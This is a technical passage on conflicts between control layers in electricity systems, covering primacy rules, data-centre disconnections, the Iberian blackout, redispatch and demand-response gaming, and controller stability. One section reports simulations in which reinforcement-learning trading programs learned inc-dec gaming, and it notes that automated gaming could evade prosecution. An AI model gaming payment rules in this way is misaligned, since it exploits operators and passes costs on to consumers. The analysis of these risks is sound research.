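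This should prevent events that would overload a line, but it may miss the other kind of conflict. Suppose NESO pays customers behind a full export line to charge their cars. The extra demand relieves the line, so the regional company has no safety reason to object. The ANM software then lets a curtailed wind farm generate more, so the national surplus is as large as before. The cars at least use wind power that would otherwise have been wasted.

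An older NESO service called MW Dispatch also uses regional primacy. The regional companies start reporting three weeks ahead which generators will be unavailable, and one company can update this information about every 15 seconds. In June 2026, NESO was still comparing costs and benefits for the reserve and frequency services. It had begun to receive data on possible conflicts from the regional companies, which ENA did not have in 2025. NESO expected a primacy rule from Elexon in August.

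A rule for these services would still depend on better information. NESO buys most of them a day ahead, so regional primacy needs a forecast of which lines will be full the next day. Elexon is building a shared register of flexible equipment, due by 30 September 2027, which could fix mismatched identifiers. Ofgem's *Market Facilitator and Flexibility Market Asset Registration (FMAR) annual performance assessment report* (2026) gave Elexon four out of five for its work as market facilitator but two out of five for the register. Elexon's early proposal included a module on grid constraints, but the first release was to concentrate on equipment and service providers.

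NESO primacy is further off, because it needs changes to the ANM software as well as better forecasts. The ABCD partners planned to test hold mode with real equipment and then on a live part of the network. In January 2025, ENA still said that ANM systems did not hold room open, and the exclusions NESO has introduced since then don't require them to. When NESO asked the network companies in April 2026 how confident they were in its principles for reforming power dispatch, ENA (2026) answered three out of five on their behalf. The principles did not mention the needs of the regional networks, and ENA said its members would need to see primacy rules in use before their confidence could rise.

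## Equipment that protects itself and the stability of the grid

Britain's network operators can negotiate in advance over whose instruction comes first, but equipment that protects itself follows a simpler rule. If the voltage leaves a set range, it disconnects, whatever any other controller has ordered. A solar farm stops supplying power, and a data centre switches to its backup supply. One disconnection hardly matters to a large grid, but many owners use similar settings, so one disturbance can disconnect all their equipment at once. This happened to data centres in Virginia in 2024 and 2026. In Spain and Portugal in April 2025, each group of power plants that disconnected raised the voltage for the rest, and both countries lost power.

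### How a data centre leaves the grid

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches a data centre's computers to a battery as soon as the grid voltage dips. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, explains that these batteries last only long enough to cover a brief dip or the time a backup generator takes to start. The voltage usually recovers within milliseconds, and the UPS then returns the computers to the grid. Another type of UPS uses a flywheel and a diesel engine. It starts the engine at the first dip, and staff typically have to switch the computers back to the grid by hand.

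Some data centres also count the dips. The typical rule is:

if 3 dips occur within 1 minute: move to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects the site

This is sensible for the owner, because three dips in a minute suggest that the trouble on the grid isn't over, and each dip uses some of a small battery's charge.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges, failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. Circuit breakers disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds. They then reconnected it automatically, which is called reclosing, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, last only a moment. When a fault is permanent, each attempt causes another short circuit and another voltage dip. The breakers at each end of the line made three attempts, and the first attempts at the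 two ends coincided.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Length (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Arrester fails | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reconnect | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | End A reconnects | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | End B reconnects | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | End A reconnects | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | End B reconnects | 59 |

During the dips, the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of nominal. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. With less power flowing, the voltage rose to 1.07 times nominal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it. The frequency reached 60.047 Hz.

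NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the counters. No minute contained more than four dips, so a counter set to five would have kept its data centre on the grid. A counter set to four would only have delayed the transfer, by about five seconds. The utility could also have spaced its reclosing attempts so that no minute contained three dips. This was mainly a problem of information, because either side could have prevented most of the loss if it had known the other's settings.

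### A larger loss in 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia pulled out of its fitting. Dominion, the local utility, blames badly tightened bolts that made the joint overheat. About 3,800 MW of data centre demand moved to backup power (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). This was 3.8% of PJM's total load and PJM's largest loss of this kind. The grid's frequency rose to 60.092 Hz.

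PJM describes two waves of load loss. The first, of 2,970 MW, followed the line faults and raised the voltage. The high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. These figures are preliminary and add up to more than the total. The timing is also uncertain, because PJM's readings show nearly the whole drop by 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline.

Counters may have contributed again. The line faulted four times in 21 seconds, and the first wave of demand disconnected three seconds after the fourth fault. But neither PJM nor Dominion has named counters as the cause. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, says the data centres are too sensitive to voltage. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for Amazon's data centres, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that the 2024 problem was a lack of coordination, not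 sensitivity. The 2024 figures support Savalia, since 84% of the lost demand disconnected at the third dip, after two equally severe dips. Nobody has published enough detail to tell whether the 2026 event had the same cause.

Neither event caused a blackout, and the data centres' backup supplies worked. In 2026, PJM brought its area control error back within limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 allowed, and the data centres returned to grid power within half an hour. But the peak loads of Dominion's two main clusters total about 6,400 MW, so a larger loss is possible.

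### Why identical settings are dangerous

Suppose 30 data centres each draw 100 MW, and each switches to backup power in one line fault out of 20. If they respond independently, the grid loses 150 MW of demand per fault on average, and the chance of losing 1,000 MW or more is about one in a million. If they all have the same settings and measure the same voltage, the average is still 150 MW, but one fault in 20 removes all 3,000 MW and the rest remove none.

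Each data centre switches to backup power equally often in both cases, so an owner can't detect the danger from the site's own records. Savalia writes that the industry copied its designs from campus to campus, and that "correlated design produced correlated tripping". In northern Virginia the data centres are also close together, so they all measure nearly the same voltage dip.

Varying the settings from site to site would spread out disconnections that would otherwise happen at once, as random start times do for car charging. It would help less if each disconnection pushed the voltage towards the next site's threshold. The second wave in Virginia may have started this way, and in Spain the process continued until the grid collapsed.

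### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. Bialek (2026) puts the number of people affected at 55 million. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) identifies many interacting causes and no single root cause. Several of these causes involved controllers that failed to respond to high voltage or made it worse.

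Spain's wind and solar farms generally ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output:

reactive power absorbed = *k* × active power

Unlike a volt-var curve, this rule does not depend on voltage. If *k* is 0.2, a solar farm that cuts its output from 100 to 50 MW also cuts its absorption from 20 to 10 megavars. This raises the voltage, even if it is already too high. The farms were following Spanish regulations. RAP's *Remembering the 28th of April* notes that such plants can help control voltage, as they do in other countries, and that Spain had planned to require this later in 2025.

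Conventional power stations were supposed to control the voltage, but several often absorbed or supplied less reactive power than required. The rules set no standard for how quickly they had to respond and no financial penalty for falling short.

In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines within Spain. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's report, explains that these measures worked but raised the voltage, because they left the lines more lightly loaded and lightly loaded lines inject reactive power into the grid.

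The voltage had also been low at times during the swings, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Operators could reconnect the reactors only by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The voltage then began to rise quickly. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, which also reduced the reactive power they absorbed. Some small solar systems disconnected, followed by whole groups of plants.

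| Time | Location | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 |

Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and pushed the voltage higher. By 12:33:19, generators in Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with those in the rest of Europe. Emergency systems automatically disconnected customers to stop the frequency from falling. These systems worked as designed, but they were built mainly to handle a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further.

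The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have kept the two countries' grids synchronised with those of their neighbours.

### Correct and incorrect disconnections

Spanish rules required plants to stay connected at voltages up to 435 or 440 kV on the 400 kV network, depending on when they entered service. The panel found that some plants had lower thresholds and disconnected too early. Some also disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. But correct disconnections can continue a cascade that an incorrect one started. In the example below, which is invented except for the required limits, every disconnection raises the voltage by 5 kV.

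| Plant | Must stay connected up to (kV) | Disconnects at (kV) | Voltage afterwards (kV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 435 | 431 | 436 |
| B | 435 | 436 | 441 |
| C | 440 | 441 | 446 |

The cascade starts when the voltage reaches 431 kV. Only plant A breaks the rule, and if its threshold had been 436 kV, the cascade wouldn't have started. But if another disturbance had then raised the voltage to 436 kV, A and B would have disconnected correctly and C would have followed. Enforcing the rule therefore raises the voltage at which a cascade can start but doesn't rule one out.

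Spain already had little headroom, because its rules allowed the grid to reach 435 kV at times, the same voltage at which some plants could disconnect. The usual European maximum is 420 kV, and the panel recommends that Spain apply it strictly.

The real disconnections are harder to sort into correct and incorrect ones. At one substation in Badajoz, the voltage was 435.4 kV when the disconnection occurred, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. That voltage justified disconnecting a plant with the 435 kV limit, but not one with the 440 kV limit. The loss of generation may also have affected the reading.

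Many plants also connect to the grid through shared substations, which have their own protection. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, reports that fast voltage changes on the 400 kV network caused overvoltage on the 220 kV side of these substations and made them disconnect. A plant behind one of them would have lost its connection even if its own settings were correct. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid, called for a review of the settings in these shared networks.

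Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, told Science Media Centre Spain in *Final blackout report by European operators* that the panel could not get data on certain disconnections before the blackout. The owners said they did not record such events.

### Ride-through requirements

A ride-through requirement specifies how far the voltage can depart from normal, and for how long, before equipment may disconnect. Wind and solar farms once had a problem similar to that of data centres, because their inverters disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019, and mandatory standards followed.

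Texas now has such a requirement for large data centres. State regulators approved it in July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, explains that the rule covers voltage, frequency and how data centres return to normal consumption. If thousands of megawatts came back at once, they would disturb the grid again. A draft paper from a NERC working group recommends the Texas rule as a baseline for the rest of NERC's territory, with local changes where studies support them.

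NERC's own standards don't yet apply to data centres, so it has addressed its warnings to grid companies. A Level 2 alert in September 2025 recommended practices for connecting, studying, testing and operating large loads. The replies showed that most companies lacked adequate procedures. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), a Level 3 alert issued on 4 May, asks them to take seven actions:

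1. Collect data on each site, including its UPS settings and the conditions under which it leaves and rejoins the grid.
2. Identify faults that could make many sites disconnect together.
3. Repeat the relevant studies when a site grows, changes its settings or takes on a different kind of work.
4. Test new sites, if possible by moving the voltage 10% up and down while the computers are running.
5. Correct weaknesses on the grid side, and help owners improve ride-through as far as their equipment allows.
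6. Install recorders that capture how each site responds to faults.
7. Set up direct communication with the people who run the sites.

Companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking the seven actions. The large Virginia event came 12 days before the reports were due.

Binding rules will take longer. On 16 July, FERC ordered NERC to submit its first standards for these loads by 31 December 2026. Wharton expects those standards to cover connection requirements and data for grid models, and expects minimum ride-through requirements to follow in 2027.

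NERC also plans to register data centre owners and operators, which would let it regulate them directly. In May, its draft covered sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kV or more. By August, the thresholds had risen to 50 MW and 100 kV. A higher threshold reduces paperwork, but small sites with identical settings can together cause a large loss. In Spain, data from two inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop solar systems disconnected as the grid voltage rose. The panel recommends ride-through requirements for small solar systems too, even though each supplies less than a megawatt.

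### The case for letting equipment protect itself

Savalia summarizes the owner's reasoning as "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything". The owner pays for any damage from staying connected, while everyone on the grid shares the benefit. Even if the computers survive a dip, the cooling equipment may stop, and a data centre can't work for long without it.

The grid also depends on equipment protecting itself. High voltage can destroy an inverter, and a plant with destroyed inverters can't help restore power after a blackout. A ride-through requirement therefore has to let equipment disconnect beyond some voltage or after some time. NERC accepts this limit by asking for improvements only as far as equipment allows.

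In principle, a data centre with a battery UPS could ride through a brief dip at little cost. The battery would power the computers during the dip, and they would return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovered. The owner would mainly have to replace the counter or raise its setting. Savalia expects higher costs in practice, because some sites would have to let disturbances reach further into the building than their designs permit. Some UPS software doesn't allow the necessary adjustments, and redesigning a site can take years. Owners would also have to share their protection settings, install recorders and run tests with their computers switched on. Some existing equipment can't meet the requirement.

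Savalia still wants the industry to accept ride-through, partly because grid operators may offer faster connections to data centres that can reduce their demand on request. An owner whose site drops off the grid without warning will find it hard to sell that service. In return, Savalia asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences so that data centres can choose compatible settings.

Planners in Texas already give owners a reason to share their settings. When planners don't know how a site will respond, they assume that it disconnects if the voltage stays below 75% of nominal for 20 milliseconds, and that it doesn't reconnect during the simulation. An owner who can show that a site performs better gets a more favourable model. All six dips in Virginia in 2024 met the default condition, so a planner using it would have predicted that every data centre would disconnect at the first dip.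 But most of the demand lost that evening stayed connected until the third.

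## Redispatch markets and demand-response payments: when the lower layer exploits the rule

Unlike a data centre that disconnects to protect itself, some power stations and factories can profit from the trouble they cause on the grid, because grid operators pay them to relieve it. A power station can sell electricity that a line has no room for and earn money when the operator cancels the delivery. A factory can raise its consumption for a week and then earn money for going back to normal. Both exploit the operator's rule, because the owner earns more without providing what the operator meant to buy.

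### Selling power that a line cannot carry

In most of Europe, each country or large region has one wholesale electricity price. Companies trade most of the next day's power as if the lines inside that region had unlimited capacity. The grid operator then checks whether the planned output would overload any line. If it would, the operator has power stations on one side of the line produce less and stations on the other side produce more. This is called redispatch, and NESO's payment to wind farm A in the British example was one form of it.

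Some operators run a second market for these changes. A power station that has already sold its output saves fuel by not running, so it can afford to buy that output back from the operator for any price below the cost of the fuel.

Suppose customers in the south of a country need 3,000 MW, and the line from the north can carry 1,200 MW. Northern stations can produce 1,000 MW at €20 per megawatt-hour, 500 MW at €30 and 300 MW at €70. The south has plenty of stations that can produce at €60, so the market price is €60 everywhere. In the second market, every northern station that buys back its output pays the lowest bid the operator accepts.

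If the €70 stations stay off, as they should, the other northern stations sell 1,500 MW and the operator has to cut 300 MW. The €30 stations buy that amount back at €30, and the operator pays southern stations €60 to replace it. But the €70 stations can also sell their 300 MW at €60, and the operator then has to cut 600 MW. It accepts the €70 stations' bids first because they bid more than the €30 stations to avoid running. It still has to cut 300 MW from the €30 stations, whose bids keep the price at €30.

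| | €70 stations stay off | €70 stations sell anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Northern output sold (MW) | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Cut needed (MW) | 300 | 600 |
| Northern output after the cut (MW) | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Operator's cost (€ per hour) | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Profit of the €70 stations (€ per hour) | 0 | 9,000 |

The €70 stations earn €30 per megawatt-hour for producing nothing. Economists call this increase-decrease or "inc-dec" gaming, because a station increases its planned output so that the operator will have to decrease it. Actual output is the same in both columns, and the operator's extra cost equals the stations' profit. In practice the operator also has to correct twice as much before delivery. An investor might even keep a €70 station open in the north, where nobody needs it to run.

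Stations in the south can do the opposite, holding output back from the market to sell it for redispatch. If the operator had to pay €80 for extra output there, a station with costs of €50 would earn €30 this way, compared with €10 from selling at the market price.

### Why competition doesn't stop it

*Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets* (Hirth and Schlecht, 2020) uses a game-theoretic model to show that inc-dec gaming pays even under perfect competition. Regulators often associate this kind of profit with market power, which a company has when it can shift a price through its own offers. But the €70 stations in the example could be 30 small plants with 30 owners. None could move either price, and each would earn €30 per megawatt-hour whatever the other 29 did. The profit exists because northern power has two prices, €60 in a market that leaves out the line and €30 in one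 that includes it.

The strategy carries some risk. If the line turns out to have room, a €70 station has to run and loses €10 per megawatt-hour. With *p* as the chance of congestion,

expected profit = 30*p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 10

so gaming pays on average whenever congestion is more than 25% likely. Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets*, analyse a more realistic model with a limited number of companies that don't know each other's costs. Gaming is still rational there, even with strong competition and uncertainty about the network. They tried seven variations in market conditions and design, and none eliminated it. CEER (2024), the association of European energy regulators, likewise expects rational companies to exploit such opportunities eventually.

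The historical evidence is more encouraging. EWE NETZ (2022), a German network company, reviewed other countries' experience and found that countermeasures had greatly reduced the extra costs. It found no redispatch market that had closed because of inc-dec gaming in the absence of market power. Market power, sometimes combined with inc-dec gaming, had led to design changes in almost every country it examined. The Hertie School, summarising Hirth and Schlecht's survey of past cases, also reports that gaming usually led to a redesign or action by regulators. The two accounts differ mainly on the role of market power. If market power were the main cause, supervising a few large companies might be enough, but the 30 small plants in the example would escape it.

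### Local prices, verified costs and contracts

The most direct remedy is to include the line's limit in the first market. Under nodal pricing, which sets a separate price at each location, power in the example would cost €30 in the north and €60 in the south, so the €70 stations would have no reason to sell. According to EWE NETZ, problems with redispatch pushed California towards this system. The gap between stages closes only if every stage uses the same line limits. Pechan, Brandstätt and colleagues point out in *Risks and incentives for gaming in electricity redispatch markets* that any two-stage design lets companies choose strategically between the stages. In Europe, moving to smaller price areas is also politically difficult.

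Germany instead requires power stations to take part in redispatch and compensates them according to their costs. A station that has sold power at €60 per megawatt-hour and is then ordered not to run pays back the fuel cost it has saved. A station with fuel costs of €70 would therefore lose €10 per megawatt-hour by gaming, while one with fuel costs of €30 would keep €30, the same as it would have earned by running.

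This works only if the operator can check the costs. A €70 station that successfully declared costs of €30 would get its €30 profit back. It is fairly easy to verify fuel bills, but not what it costs a factory to stop a machine. *Congestion Management & System Operation*, from Hirth's consultancy Neon, describes fair compensation for flexible demand as hard to determine. Neon has been helping two German grid operators refine auction and compensation rules for such demand.

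Operators can also cap redispatch prices or fix them in long-term contracts. If a contract set the buy-back price in the example at €50 instead of €30, the profit from gaming would fall to €10, and congestion would have to be more than 50% likely for the strategy to pay. Van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements*, note that such measures narrow the price gap without removing the incentive. They also review proposals to choose bids partly at random, which makes gaming riskier. This can work with many bidders, but local networks usually have few. Monitoring is less effective when companies submit plans that look reasonable for the equipment they own.

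### Paying people not to use electricity

Grid operators also pay customers to use less electricity when supplies are short or expensive. The usual formula is

payment = price × (baseline − actual use)

As in the building tests, the baseline is an estimate of normal use, which operators calculate from the customer's earlier consumption. A customer can therefore earn more by lowering actual use, as the operator intends, or by raising the baseline. Redispatch has the same weakness, because the operator pays a station to change its output from the amount it has sold, and that amount serves as the baseline.

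FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) concerns Enerwise, a company that signed up customers to cut their demand in PJM emergencies. One available method measured the cut against a baseline of the customer's use in the two hours before the emergency, which encouraged customers to use more power just before a shortage. Staff at Baltimore's stadium authority, one of those customers, said that in May 2009 Enerwise told them to "turn on everything" they could before each event. On 24 September 2010, PJM announced an emergency that would begin two hours later. Witnesses then saw the lights come on at the Camden Yards baseball park, although the Orioles weren't playing there that day.

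Enerwise earned nothing from the lights, because PJM spotted the irregular consumption. The unjust profit of $20,726 came instead from its promise of 4.6 MW of reductions for the year from June 2009. Of that, 3.6 MW depended on running two backup generators together, even though they could cut out when both were on. For PJM's test in August 2009, Enerwise sent an engineer to arrange a temporary fix. It later agreed to repay the profit, pay a $780,000 penalty and spend $500,000 on better metering and controls for customers, but neither admitted nor denied manipulation.

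### Seven days that paid for 38

A longer baseline period did not prevent a much larger scheme in Indiana. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how the industrial gas company Linde earned money from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, between August 2017 and July 2022. Linde's plant, which separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon, can draw up to 330 MW.

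MISO based the plant's baseline on its average use on certain days within the previous 45, normally leaving out days on which MISO had accepted an offer to reduce demand. Without this exclusion, a customer that really cut its demand would lower its own baseline and earn less the next time. But the exclusion also froze the baseline for as long as MISO kept accepting offers. Linde calculated that seven days of high consumption, enough to cover weekdays and a weekend, would set the baseline for the next 38 days.

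Suppose a plant that needs 200 MW runs at 300 MW for seven days and then returns to 200 MW.

extra electricity used = 7 × 24 × 100 = 16,800 MWh

"reduction" sold = 38 × 24 × 100 = 91,200 MWh

At a constant price of $30, the plant spends $504,000 on electricity it doesn't need and receives $2,736,000. From 2020, Linde ran some equipment only to use more electricity and released the resulting gases into the air.

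FERC (2020) recounts allegations of the same trick in an earlier case. The Lincoln paper mill in New England allegedly cut its own generation while the grid operator measured its baseline, then offered reductions at the lowest permitted price, which froze the inflated baseline.

Linde received about $48.5 million, and NIPSCO, the utility that submitted Linde's offers, received another $7.7 million. MISO recovered the payments from companies in its market, including NIPSCO, which passed its share on to households and businesses. Under the settlement, Linde and NIPSCO gave up the full amounts and Linde paid a $10.5 million penalty.

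### Breaking a rule and using it

MISO's formula produced Linde's inflated baseline. FERC's investigators relied on a different rule, which requires sellers to follow MISO's instructions to change their output, and did not say that Linde had misapplied the formula. Linde had fixed its operating plan in advance and did not alter it when MISO accepted an offer, so the investigators concluded it had never responded to an instruction. Linde and NIPSCO accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violation.

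Other cases involve a plain breach. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) found that a company called Ketchup Caddy had registered customers for demand reduction without their knowledge or consent, which an auditor could establish by calling them. Enerwise's test also misrepresented what the two generators could reliably do. A 2026 settlement with Terra-Gen is a mixed case. Investigators examined whether the company had avoided orders to lower its output in California by disconnecting equipment from the automatic control signal or claiming unjustified outages. According to FERC, Terra-Gen admitted breaking market rules but neither admitted nor denied manipulation.

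A power station can engage in inc-dec gaming using only permitted actions. It sells at the public price, obeys the operator's order and tells no lies. A regulator can forbid the strategy, but must then show that the station sold its power in order to buy it back, not because it misjudged its costs or the weather.

Payments for energy efficiency raise the same problem as baselines, because they depend on what customers would have done anyway. In April 2026, FERC found that American Efficient had collected payments in PJM and MISO for a project that did not reduce energy use. It ordered the company and its affiliates to repay about $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty. FERC lists the case as pending.

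### Programs that find the strategy

People devised the schemes in the FERC cases. The evidence that programs can also game these payments comes from simulations.

Van der Holst and colleagues simulated a company that charges 15,000 electric cars at two points on a local network. One version of its program minimised the cost of buying electricity a day ahead. Another also counted the €100 per megawatt-hour that the operator would pay it to cancel charging, and predicted the operator's response. With price forecasts for 27 June 2023, the second version planned more charging between 5 and 7 p.m., when other households were already using a lot of power. This plan would have overloaded a cable. The program only planned charging that the cars could physically do, so the operator couldn't detect the gaming by looking for impossible schedules.

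The program forecast an average saving of about €404 from gaming, but gaming raised the company's actual costs by 16.4%. Electricity cost close to €100 that day, so the payments for cancelling were little more than the company had spent. The network operator's costs also rose, so gaming can harm the upper layer even when the lower layer gains nothing.

The car-charging program didn't discover the strategy unprompted, since its designers had included the redispatch payment and a model of the operator's decisions. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that bring a higher reward, is a better test. Van der Holst and colleagues cite two studies, by Zhang et al. and Ye et al., in which several such programs traded in simulated local markets. The programs learned inc-dec gaming as their best strategy, even though they had no network data or information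 about each other's costs.

The earlier example suggests why this is easy to learn. If the line is congested half the time, a €70 station that sells every day earns €30 or loses €10 per megawatt-hour, which averages €10, while staying off earns nothing. A program that tries both actions often enough will settle on selling, even if it has no data on the line. Its designers have to reward the program for income from both markets, but they don't have to mention gaming.

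Programs can learn the strategy in simulated markets, but these results do not show how often they would do so in real ones. Van der Holst and colleagues' review gives no measure of how robust the learned strategies were. A real market also offers fewer chances to learn from mistakes, and the losses on 27 June show how much the strategy depends on price forecasts.

Automated gaming could be harder to prosecute. The case against Enerwise drew on testimony about its instructions, and the case against Linde drew on its advance planning. A company whose program had learned to game the rules by trial and error might have no such instructions or plans for investigators to find.

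### Comparing the repairs

Audits and penalties leave the payment rule as it is and rely on deterrence. Ignoring legal costs and damage to reputation, a scheme breaks even on average when

chance of detection = money gained ÷ (money gained + penalty)

The table uses the amount each company had to repay as the money gained.

| Case | Repayment | Penalty | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
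| Enerwise, 2013 | $20,726 | $780,000 | 2.6% |
| American Efficient, 2026 (pending) | $410 million | $722 million | 36% |
| Linde, 2024 | $48.5 million | $10.5 million | 82% |

By this measure, a company in Linde's position would profit on average unless its chance of getting caught was at least 82%. FERC took Linde's cooperation into account when it set the penalty, but deterrence depends on what a company expects to pay.

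Operators can make a scheme less profitable by changing the payment rule. After a steel mill gamed MISO's payments, MISO's independent market monitor proposed setting a minimum price for demand-reduction offers and requiring customers to sign statements of their expected consumption, according to RTO Insider's *IMM Presses MISO for New Rules After DR Market Gaming* (2023). The minimum price would stop customers from making offers so low that MISO accepted them nearly every day. The signed statement would make some uses of the formula a breach, because a customer that inflated its baseline would also have to lie about its expected consumption.

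In November 2024, MISO abolished a participation category for "batch-load" customers. Patton (2025), who heads the monitoring firm, says in *IMM Quarterly Report* that performance has improved dramatically since then. He still wanted penalties for customers and generators that fail to deliver. During an emergency on 23 June 2025, MISO called on 565 MW of emergency supply in its Midwest region, and only 45% of it performed.

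Customers would have no incentive to inflate their baseline if the operator based it on something they can't influence. The operator could use the consumption of similar customers, but a 330 MW gas plant has few equivalents. It could also make customers buy their baseline in advance. If the plant in the earlier example had to buy 300 MW at $30 and could sell back the unused 100 MW only at $30, it would earn nothing by inflating its baseline. This protection fails if the two prices differ. The simulated car-charging company had bought its planned electricity, but it still expected to profit from gaming because it expected to pay less than the €100 it would receive for cancelling.

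Where that isn't possible, an operator can limit how much power a company can schedule. Some Dutch customers pay lower network charges in return for accepting a smaller connection at certain times. In van der Holst and colleagues' simulation, the operator could reduce the two charging sites from 12 and 6 MW to 2 MW each, for up to three hours a day. This cut its redispatch costs by 24.4% if it planned only for ordinary congestion and by 31.0% if it anticipated gaming. In the second case the charging company's costs also fell by about 2%, because the limits prevented some of its losing bets. These figures are upper bounds, since each side knew the other's objectives and data. The Dutch contract that the simulation is based on also allows such limits in only 15% of the hours in a year, so an operator would have to save them for the days when gaming was most likely.

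## Coordination schemes compared

Some conflicts in the eight energy cases came from incompatible aims, and others from poor timing or missing information. In the table, aims count as different if the conflict would have continued even with accurate measurements and well-matched speeds.

| Case | Failure | Did the aims differ? | Main repair | Evidence for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Heating works against cooling; mild hunting | Yes, comfort against energy use | Central setpoints follow the rooms' requests; fan-power feedback for grid requests | Setpoint resets in daily use; fan feedback only simulated |
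| Data centres | Two controllers set one processor's speed | Yes, efficiency against a power limit | The cap changes the other controller's target; the lowest budget applies | Original design simulated; related schemes in use at Facebook and Meta |
| Inverters and tap changers | Oscillation | Mostly no; gains and delays caused it | Smaller steps; slow taps with fast inverters | Mostly simulated |
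| Electricity prices | Oscillation; synchronised peaks | Partly; a national price leaves out the local transformer | Damped prices, random starts, scheduled charging | Scheduling tested in a field experiment; the rest mostly simulated |
| PJM batteries | Two signals cancel each other | Partly; the batteries had to recharge, but PJM calculated the signals separately | Joint calculation, later a single signal | In operation |
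| British networks | Local software cancels national instructions | Sometimes; often the software only lacked information | Primacy rules; hold mode | Regional primacy in two services; hold mode tested offline |
| Self-protecting equipment | Many sites disconnect together | Partly; owners also didn't know the grid's reclosing settings | Ride-through requirements | In force for large data centres in Texas since August 2026 |
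| Redispatch and demand-reduction payments | Exploitation | Yes | Local prices, verified costs, better baselines | Local prices and verified costs in use; connection limits only simulated |

Repairs are furthest along where one organisation controls both layers. Facebook could install power caps in all its data centres, and PJM could replace its own signal, although the battery owners fought the change for three years. Where separate organisations have to agree, as in Great Britain, most repairs are new or untested.

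Most of these repairs rely on at least one of five schemes: making one layer slower than the other, acting through the lower layer's target, setting limits, fixing priorities and setting prices.

### Timescale separation

Grid operators keep their area controllers slow so that the governors can settle first. The mathematics behind this practice is singular perturbation theory. Let *x* be the upper layer's command and *y* the lower layer's response:

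ε × (rate of change of *y*) = *p*(*x*, *y*)

rate of change of *x* = *q*(*x*, *y*)

A small ε means that the lower layer is fast. If ε were zero, *y* would always be at its settled value for the current command, *y\*(x)*. An engineer can check two simpler systems: the lower layer with a fixed command, and the upper layer as if the lower one responded instantly. If both are stable and meet some technical conditions, the full system is stable for any ε below a certain limit.

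Two layers that each pass their own check can still be unstable together if ε is above that limit. Suppose the upper layer changes its command at a rate of *k* times the error. The lower layer passes the command through two delays in a row, a slow valve and a slow heating coil, each with a time constant of *T* seconds. The upper layer would be stable for any *k* if the lower layer responded instantly, and the lower layer is stable for any fixed command. Together they are stable only if

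*k* < 2 ÷ *T*

With *T* = 10 seconds, *k* has to stay below 0.2 per second. Halving the delays would double the limit.

Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, prove a general version for an upper layer that moves step by step towards the lowest cost. The system is stable if

gain < γ ÷ (ζ × *L*)

where γ measures how quickly the lower layer settles, ζ how much a new command disturbs it, and *L* how strongly the upper layer reacts to a lower layer that hasn't settled yet. Engineers can often estimate these numbers from measurements, without a full model.

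The guarantee can be far more restrictive than necessary. In one of the paper's two random test problems, the system became unstable at about 10 times the permitted gain. In the other, it was still stable at 200 times the permitted gain, though slow to settle, and became unstable only above 290 times. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) notes that less restrictive guarantees exist, but only for linear systems with convex costs, where every local minimum is also a global one.

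Designers often follow a rule of thumb that each layer should be at least ten times slower than the one below. *A Theoretical Framework for Virtual Power Plant Integration* (2025) proves that four layers are stable under this condition. The top layer is then at least 1,000 times slower than the bottom one. If the bottom layer takes a second, the top one takes at least about 17 minutes, which is too slow for some problems.

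Making an upper layer slower doesn't help if its corrections stay the same size as the error shrinks. Hauswirth and colleagues show that such a controller keeps jumping from one side of the target to the other, whatever its gain. Trim and respond also moves setpoints in fixed steps, which is one reason the setpoints hardly ever settle.

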